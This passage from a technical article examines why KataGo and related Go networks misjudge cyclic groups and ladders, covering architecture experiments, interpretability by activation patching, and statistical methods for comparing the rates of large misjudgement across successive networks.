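### Convolutions and transformers

If convolutions cause the error, a network without them should avoid it. In a transformer, every point on the board can receive information from every other point in a single layer. When Wu wrote about the hypothesis in early 2023, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better at Go and knew of nobody who had tried one.

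Tseng and colleagues tried this the following year by training a 16-layer vision transformer for 563 GPU-days, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version with further training won most of its games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Pelrine beat it with a cyclic attack too. *Vision transformer* puts the point of no return in that game at move 208.

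Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the error, which leaves AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general as possible causes. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. Their result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions. It weakens the idea of double counting less, because a transformer still has to work out which stones belong to one group and could do so by passing information along the connections, layer by layer. The experiment shows that a network without convolutions can make the error, but it does not show that both kinds of network make it for the same reason.

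In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a network of seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks with one of ten convolutional blocks. To save computing time, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. Since both networks had the same training data, differences between them should come mainly from the architecture.

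In 24 games where KataGo had formed a ring against the cyclic adversary, an extra output on each network predicted the final owner of each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A fully confident prediction of the wrong owner has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore did much worse than a constant output of 0, so it must have confidently predicted the wrong owner for many points. The mixed network did far better, but still no better on average than a constant output of 0.

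The researchers then had both networks play 720 games against the adversary from positions with the ring already on the board. The adversary won 70.4% of the games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. This is good evidence that architecture affects how well a network generalises to rings from the same games, but it doesn't show that the mixed network is safe, because the adversary had trained against KataGo. Tseng's transformer also looked fairly secure until its adversary was trained further.

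The mixed design can also play better than a network with only one type of block, which may bear on Tseng's result. On a 9 by 9 board, Ju and colleagues used self-play to train networks with different combinations of six blocks, then tested them against four KataGo networks. Six transformer blocks won 39.9% of the games, six convolutional blocks 54.6%, and the best mixture 60.8%. A pure transformer may therefore be a poor test of what transformer layers can contribute. Nobody appears to have trained a mixed network by self-play on the full board and then trained a new cyclic adversary against it, which would be a fairer comparison with Tseng's experiment.

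The mixed network was also better at ladders. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a small additional output to predict whether the defender escapes. It was right for 80.0% of 166,500 test positions with the mixed network and 59.2% with the convolutional one. These figures understate what the networks had learned, because the test counted every uncertain prediction as wrong. As with rings, however, the test measured an added output, not the value function itself.

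### Results that depend on parity

Some games, such as Nim, are difficult for a different reason. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play when every column has an even number of ones, and can force a win otherwise.

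In binary, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1. The opponent then faces 001, 100 and 101, where every column has an even number of 1s. Adding a counter to any heap, or removing one, would make this lost position a won one. Chomp is just as sensitive to small changes, but nobody knows such a simple rule for it.

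The parities that decide who is winning in Nim are hard to learn step by step, because taking only some of the heaps into account doesn't help predict the winner. Suppose the heaps have random sizes from 0 to 15 and the network ignores one of them. For any sizes of the other heaps, exactly one of the 16 possible sizes of the ignored heap makes the position lost for the player to move. The network's best estimate of that player's chance of winning is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, in every position. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but in the 1 in 16 positions where the opponent is winning, the network gives the opponent only a 0.06 chance, which is a large misjudgement.

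The same weakness produces smaller errors with other training data. If good players produce the positions, the winner leaves an even count after each turn, so about half the positions are lost for the player to move. The network would then output about 0.5, and none of its errors would be large misjudgements. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found that AlphaZero-style training can learn Nim on small boards but slows down sharply as the board grows.

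Go fights in which one liberty decides who captures whom, as in problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, somewhat resemble Nim, where a small change reverses the true result but the network's value does not change to match. The error with rings is different because breaking the ring in the matched Go positions changes the network's value drastically but leaves the true result the same. Parity may therefore explain some errors in closely balanced races, but it is a poor explanation for errors with cyclic groups.

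### Looking inside the networks

The proposed explanations are about what a network calculates, so researchers can look for those calculations in its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. A convolutional Go network stores them in channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The strongest Leela Zero network has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels.

The most detailed result comes from a comparison of 50 pairs of boards with ladders. In each pair, one board had a stone in the ladder's path that would let the defender escape, and the other did not. Leela Zero's policy gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it. The researchers then ran the network on a board without the stone, but replaced some activations with those from the matching board that had it. This technique, activation patching, tests whether those activations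 cause the difference in probability or are only correlated with it.

Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information in this network travels at most two points per block, so the judgement forms about as early as it could. However, the channel responds in almost the same way when no ladder is on the board, and ladders in other directions depend on other channels, so this channel alone is not enough to identify ladders. The experiment also measured only the policy, and the value depends on information spread across more channels.

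*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares the activations of nine versions of KataGo's network on a position with a doomed ring. Two of these versions had already trained on cyclic positions. Their activations differed little in the early layers from those of the version that the adversary had beaten. The most recent version began to differ gradually after layer 11, and the difference was clear from about layer 16 onward, especially around layers 21 and 22.

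At layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their activations differed across the whole board. The same channels differed when the researchers compared a ring with a broken ring in a single network. The difference was weaker for a ring that was truly alive, perhaps because other features of the position also led the network to evaluate that group as safe.

These differences appear late, which is consistent with message passing. A message that moves two points per block takes 14 blocks to travel once around a ring of 28 stones, whereas the ladder judgement in Leela Zero took only five blocks. But a network might recognise any large shape late, whether or not it counts liberties around it. The channels differ in both comparisons, so they are good candidates for the source of the error, although a difference in activations alone does not show that they cause it.

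Work on chess suggests another possibility, that a network's middle layers compute the right answer and its later layers override it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead. It reads out a chess network's move probabilities after each layer and shows that they can change a great deal before the output. In one position, a check on e8 has a probability of 0.5% after layer 7, 22% after layer 13 and 59% in the final policy. A pawn capture falls from 42% to 1.5% over the same layers. If KataGo's middle layers contained the correct status of a ring, an explanation of the misjudgement would have to include what the later layers do with that information.

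### A causal test with matched rings

Activation patching could test these possibilities directly. Take a position with a doomed ring and a matched position in which the ring is broken but the true result is the same. Run the network on the first position, replace selected activations with those from the second, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If x is the log odds of the value for the player who is winning, the share of the error that the replacement removes is

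R = (x_patched − x_ring)/(x_broken − x_ring).

An R near 1 would show that the replaced activations carry the error, and an R near 0 would show that they do not matter. Log odds, like log loss, still change substantially when a probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The test should use pairs where the network evaluates the broken ring correctly, because otherwise there is no error to remove.

If the network double-counts, some channel should contain a total that keeps growing from layer to layer on a ring and levels off when the ring is broken. Blocking the messages at any one stone on the ring should then restore the correct value. The same channels should cause the error on rings of different sizes, but the overcount should be smaller on rings so long that a message can barely travel all the way around. If the network has instead learned separate responses to particular shapes, activations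 that correct the value for one ring should do little to correct it for another. If later layers override a correct judgement, a simple readout from the middle layers should already identify the ring as lost.

Tests that vary liberties and eyes separately would be even more informative. A researcher could add a liberty to a broken ring without adding an eye, or add an eye without changing the number of liberties, and see which change affects the channels that stood out at layer 26.

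It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. *Adversarial Policies* describes the channels as linked to the weakness and recommends further investigation. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network said she had not looked into the cyclic attack. She added that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress, but she expected a rough explanation of the attack would not be hard to find.

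Patching cannot distinguish rarity from self-confirmation, because both are problems with the training data and could leave the same faulty rule in the network. Telling them apart would take an experiment that trains two copies of one network on the same number of ring positions. One copy would learn from the results of ordinary self-play. The other would learn from the results of games in which the attacker follows a known winning line whenever one exists. If both copies learned equally well, a shortage of examples was the main obstacle. If only the second learned, the self-play results were preventing the network from learning.

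## Comparing successive networks

Later KataGo networks generally play better than earlier ones, but this does not show that they make fewer large misjudgements, because errors in rare positions hardly affect ratings. According to KataGo's *About This Run*, the project's page on its volunteer training run, contributors had uploaded 944 networks and about two million rating games by July 2026. Each game involves two networks, so the average is about 4,300 games per network. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a certain kind of position, and an older network wins half of those games while a newer one loses them all. These losses lower the newer network's expected score by 0.0005 per game, or about a third of an Elo point. After 4,300 games between equal opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 5 points. The newer network could therefore lose every such game and still get a higher rating.

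### A fixed test

To find out whether large misjudgements become rarer, a tester has to run both networks on the same positions and count the errors:

1. Choose the positions before running either network, and do not change the set afterwards. Every position needs a known winner, from a solver or tablebase if possible and otherwise from evidence that does not depend on either network.
2. Give both networks the same rules, komi and recent moves. KataGo's networks take all of these as inputs, and a change of one point in komi can reverse the result.
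3. Record V for the winning player from the raw network, then again after searches with fixed numbers of visits, such as 100 and 10,000.
4. For each network and search length, calculate the share of positions with V below 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the 95th and 99th percentiles of log loss.
5. Match the results position by position, to count the errors that the newer network repaired and those it introduced.
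6. Calculate intervals by resampling whole games.

The percentiles also measure how extreme the errors are. If 4% of the positions have V below 0.1, the 96th percentile of log loss is about 2.3, however far below 0.1 those values are. But the 99th percentile might be 2.5 (V = 0.08) or 9.2 (V = 0.0001). The largest log loss in the set is a poor substitute because it depends on a single position and tends to grow with the size of the set.

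To resample by game, the tester selects games at random with replacement until the sample has as many games as the original set, takes all the positions from each selected game, and recalculates the difference between the networks. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The tester must use the same selected games for both networks in each repetition, because the comparison is between their values for the same positions.

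The search program has to stay the same too. KataGo switched from a search tree to a graph in March 2022, so running each network in the version of the program from its own time would mix changes in the network with changes in the search. KataGo 1.16.4, from October 2025, added an experimental cache that carries a tactic found deep in one line back to earlier positions. With such a cache on, the value of a test position can depend on which positions the program searched before it.

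Comparing networks at a fixed number of visits also favours large networks, because it ignores the extra time they take for each evaluation. KataGo's ratings have the same bias, and the project estimates that each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. A network that leads by 200 points at equal visits but runs at half the speed of its opponent would therefore be about as strong as that opponent at equal time. Equal visits are appropriate for testing what a network has learned, but someone choosing a network for a home computer needs a comparison at equal time.

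Comparing networks on rare errors requires a large test set. Suppose network A misjudges one won position in 10,000, and network B repairs half of these errors without adding any. The tester needs at least six repairs for the improvement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and finding six would take about 120,000 positions. Chess tablebases can easily supply that many. In Go, where solved positions are scarce, a tester could build separate sets of ladders, ko fights and cyclic groups. The tester would need to report the results for each set separately, because the sizes of the sets do not reflect how often each kind of position occurs in play.

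### A worked comparison

Suppose the set contains 1,000 won positions, each from a different game. A values 40 of them below 0.1 for the winning player, and B values 15 below 0.1:

| | B below 0.1 | B at 0.1 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A below 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| A at 0.1 or above | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

B repaired 30 of A's errors and made 5 new ones. The other 965 positions say nothing about which network makes more errors, since both networks are on the same side of the threshold. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, therefore uses only the 35 positions where they differ. If neither network were more prone to large misjudgements, each of the 35 would be equally likely to be a repair or a new error. The test statistic is

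χ² = (30 − 5)²/(30 + 5) = 625/35 ≈ 17.9.

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 40,000 comparisons. Treating the two networks' results as separate samples gives only 11.7, because it ignores that both networks evaluated the same positions. The share of large misjudgements fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.6).

These figures depend on the positions being independent. If all 30 repairs came from three games and all 5 new errors from one, the evidence would amount to three games against one, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance 62.5% of the time.

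The 5 new errors make up a third of B's total and 0.5% of the 960 positions that A did not misjudge, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. A developer who tested B only on A's 40 known errors would miss all 5. The developer has to look at the positions to learn whether the new errors matter. If all 5 involve the same kind of ladder, B may have lost a skill that A had, and an opponent could exploit the loss. The errors may mean very little if their values only slipped from 0.11 to 0.09.

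Successive networks can make similar numbers of errors but in very different positions. In the discussion where Wu set out his liberty-counting hypothesis, another participant imagined a network that cannot learn to recognise rings in general. After an opponent exploits it in the top left corner, it learns to avoid rings there. The opponent then switches to the top right, and the network forgets the first lesson while learning the next. The number of errors might never change, but the paired table would show many repairs and equally many new errors. KataGo forgot less than this in the nine rounds of defensive training by Tseng and colleagues, since it still beat the earlier adversaries in most games.

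### Positions chosen because a network failed

A test set made up of one network's known blind spots is biased against that network. Suppose a third network, C, also misjudges 40 of the 1,000 positions, and 20 of these are among A's errors. A and C have the same error rate on the full set. On A's 40 errors alone, A fails every time and C half the time, so C appears to have halved the error rate. Testing on C's 40 errors instead would make A look better by the same margin.

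B is better than A, but comparing them only on the positions that A misjudged exaggerates B's lead. Errors fall by 75% from A to B on those positions and by 62.5% on the full set.

Most positions that players report were noticed because a current network misjudged them, so a collection of these positions overrepresents that network's errors. The collection can still show whether a later network has corrected particular errors. Estimating the overall rate of large misjudgements requires positions chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on either network's evaluations, such as taking one random position from each game in a database.

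### Positions that enter the training data

KataGo also trains on positions that players send in to show its blind spots. In a 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that members of an online computer-Go group welcome examples of misread life-and-death problems. Once KataGo has trained on such positions, its performance on them no longer shows how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

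Training on a position can affect later networks quickly. Wu explains in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that when he trained KataGo on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, he roughly halved the window of past games used for training examples so that games from the problem would fill it sooner. A tester therefore needs to know when each position entered the training and treat every later network as having been trained on it.

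Training on selected positions can also make a network worse at evaluating other positions, which a test on the selected positions will not detect. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network that trained for a few months only on 9 by 9 boards, including large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks for that size, but according to the page it will no longer evaluate other sizes accurately. A test drawn from those trees would greatly overstate the network's overall accuracy.

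One solution is to split a collection before submitting any of it for training. For example, the tester might submit half of the positions with cyclic groups and keep the rest private, with different sizes and shapes of ring in each half. If errors decrease only on the submitted half, the network has learned those positions or shapes without learning the general pattern. Rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of a position must stay in the same half because they are the same problem.

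### Changes in overall confidence

A network's value for a position can rise above the 0.1 threshold even if the network is no better at distinguishing won positions from lost ones. If B is A rescaled with a temperature of 1.5, every value between 0.036 and 0.1 rises above 0.1. For example, 0.05 becomes 0.12. The paired table would count all of these changes as repairs, although B still favours the wrong player in each position.

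The opposite change is perhaps more likely from one generation to the next, since stronger networks typically give more extreme values. If B multiplies A's log odds by 1.5, every value between 0.1 and about 0.19 falls below 0.1. B would then appear to introduce large misjudgements, even though it ranks the positions exactly as A does.

A new network may make fewer large misjudgements than its predecessor simply because its values are less extreme. A tester can check for this by fitting a temperature to each network on a separate set of ordinary games and repeating the comparison with the rescaled values. The original values still matter because the program's search uses them. The tester can also count the won positions with V below 0.5, which rescaling doesn't change. For example, large misjudgements in 1,000 won positions might fall from 40 with network A to 15 with its successor, B. If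 A favours the wrong player in 70 of those positions and B in 68, the fall mainly reflects a change in confidence. If B favours the wrong player in only 25, it has become better at identifying the winner.

### A ladder that a later network misread

At least one reported case suggests that a later KataGo network got worse at something an earlier one could do. In June 2021, a forum user was playing a network from the volunteer run against Leela Zero when KataGo, as Black, relied on a ladder that did not work. The user waited to see whether further training would correct the error. It had not by December, when *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021) reported that the highest-rated 40-block network still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. The last network trained before the volunteer run, finished in June 2020, had no problem with the ladder.

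The ladder begins a few moves after the mistake, so KataGo can avoid the mistake only by predicting the ladder. Wu, replying as lightvector, said that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic for breaking the ladder, which he did not consider exactly a blind spot. The difference affects the remedy. Forcing the search to try an overlooked move can reveal a blind spot, but a search that already examines the right line can still evaluate it wrongly.

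sunshower asked whether continued training might introduce new blind spots. The ladder makes this plausible, but it is a single position and came to light because a later network failed on it. Choosing positions this way favours the earlier network, just as choosing A's errors favours C. The report also does not say how many playouts the earlier network had, or give either network's win probability. It therefore cannot establish that the later network made a large misjudgement by the threshold of 0.1, or that later networks misread ladders more often in general.

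Wu said he would see whether the position could be a useful training sample. If he added it to the training data, a correct answer from any later network would show that the repair had worked, but not that the network had become better at ladders it had not been trained on.

### Cyclic positions, network by network

The clearest reported improvement across generations came after KataGo's training began to include self-play games that started from cyclic positions. Two months later, Wu reported that predictions for such positions were still improving from one network to the next, with no sign of levelling off.

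lightvector, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, adds an important detail about a 60-block network from this period. Most of its improvement was in positions only a few moves before the capture of the group. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" to earlier positions over successive networks. Until then, he thought, an attacker could probably still beat KataGo by making the capture inevitable much further in advance.

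This could happen through the training loop. Suppose a network recognises a doomed ring two moves before the capture, and the search looks six moves ahead. The attacker's search can then find the win from about eight moves away, so more self-play games from that distance end in a capture. The next network learns from those results and begins to recognise the danger at eight moves, so its search can find the win from still further back. Real progress would be less regular, but each step depends on the previous network having learned the later positions.

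An average over all distances can therefore give a misleading impression of safety. Consider a hypothetical set with 100 doomed rings at each of three distances from the capture:

| Moves before the capture | Errors by the older network | Errors by the newer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 6 | 90 | 60 |
| 12 | 90 | 88 |
| All positions | 270 of 300 | 158 of 300 |

The overall error rate falls from 90% to 53%, but an attacker who can set a trap 12 moves deep can exploit almost the same weakness as before.

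Wu's observations are good evidence that targeted training can change values in a class of positions, but weaker evidence that networks lose such errors just by getting stronger. KataGo became much stronger between 2019 and 2022 and still misjudged cyclic groups badly. Wu does not give error rates or say how much the positions he checked differed from those in the training, so it is unclear how much of the change came from generalisation. Later attacks beat KataGo's defended networks, which suggests that much of the change did not come from generalisation.

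### Differences between a network and its own search

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, compared an early 20-block KataGo network with a late 40-block one. They took one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs and searched it with 100,000 visits. The stronger network's evaluations differed less from those of its own search on average, but its largest differences were more extreme.

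This sounds like evidence that large misjudgements become rarer and worse as networks improve. However, the study measured the policy, not the value. If p(a) is the probability that the raw policy gives to move a, and π(a) is the move's share of the search's visits, the difference is

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/π(a)).

D is 0 if the two distributions match. It can be large even if the network's value is perfect, for instance when two moves both win and the policy puts more probability on one while the search puts more on the other.

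A more confident policy could produce the same pattern of averages and maxima without making worse choices. Suppose there are two moves and the search gives 99% of its visits to one of them:

| Probabilities in the raw policy | D if the search agrees with the policy's first choice | D if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.18 | 2.09 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.14 | 3.82 |

If the search agrees in nine positions out of ten, the average is 1.27 for the cautious policy and 0.51 for the confident one. Both policies rank the moves identically, but the confident one has a lower average and a higher maximum.

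The search chose the policy's top-ranked move somewhat more often with the stronger network. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen counted how often this happened in four complete games. Pooled over their 956 positions, the rate was 57.5% for the early 20-block network and 61.5% for the final 40-block one. In the one amateur game, however, longer training lowered this rate for both network sizes. That game may contain positions that differ more from self-play, but a single game is too little to tell.

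Comparing a network with its own search also misses the errors they share. Before calculating D, the researchers removed every move that the search had not visited. If neither the policy nor the search considers the winning move, that move has no effect on D.

The study's sample of one position per game would also work for testing values. For each network, a tester could record V before and after the search and report how often it rises from below 0.1 to above 0.9. This would count the large misjudgements that search corrects, but finding the rest would still require known results.

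Two editions of an opening book for 9 by 9 Go allow a comparison of values on a much larger scale. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines rated as draws in the 2024 edition remained draws, while the values of many inferior moves moved closer to 0% or 100%. Many of the millions of positions changed from winning to losing, though all were relatively deep in the book. At least one edition must be wrong about each of them. The new edition's data files are about 70% larger, so longer analysis may explain the changes even if the network did not improve.

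The announcement also describes a way to trace a disagreement between two editions. The edition that rates Black higher plays Black, and the other plays White. Following the game until their evaluations agree reveals the tactic behind the disagreement. The same procedure would work for two generations of a network, but it would not reveal a tactic that both overlook.

### KataGo's networks in 2026

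KataGo's recent networks differ in size and design as well as in amount of training. The volunteer run began using a 60-block network to generate games in January 2022. In 2023 it moved to a new design with 18 larger blocks, which was about as strong and faster to run, and in 2024 it moved to a 28-block version of that design. In July 2026 the latest network in the run had 28 blocks and 512 channels, while the strongest network with a reliable rating had 40 blocks and 768 channels. A contributor known as hzy and the company ZhiziGo had trained the 40-block network, and KataGo began using it for self-play that April.

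All of these networks are convolutional. KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, and the first major transformer release followed around the start of August. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the new network gives significantly stronger analysis at the same number of playouts, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. AI Sensei, which sells analysis with KataGo, gives no figures for the misreads.

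Even a careful count of errors might not explain why the newest networks do better or worse, because their architecture, training data and training method changed together. A network that hzy released in March 2026 allows a cleaner comparison because it has the same 28-block architecture as the official networks and trained mostly on KataGo's public data, but with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Ju and colleagues similarly isolated the effect of architecture by training two kinds of network on the same human games.

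KataGo's developers distinguish a network's playing strength from its freedom from large errors. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that FD3, a privately trained network, was probably as strong as the official ones or slightly stronger in April 2025, but might fall behind on corrections for particular blind spots. A six-block network may rival some older ten-block networks at equal visits. According to the page, however, it could be unusually weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, because it has too few layers to take in the whole board. Information travels about 12 points through the network, at two points per block, while the board is 18 steps across. The page also says that a 24-block network that apparently specialises in beating other superhuman programs may play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions. These warnings come from people who know the networks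 well, but they are not measured error rates.

No one appears to have published rates of large misjudgements for successive networks of KataGo, Leela Chess Zero or any other leading program. Tests such as those by Husna and Müller show that stronger networks choose correct moves more often in solved endgames, but each test compares one weak network with one strong one and counts correct moves rather than measuring the accuracy of value estimates. The KataGo project publishes ratings for successive networks but no results on a fixed set of difficult positions.
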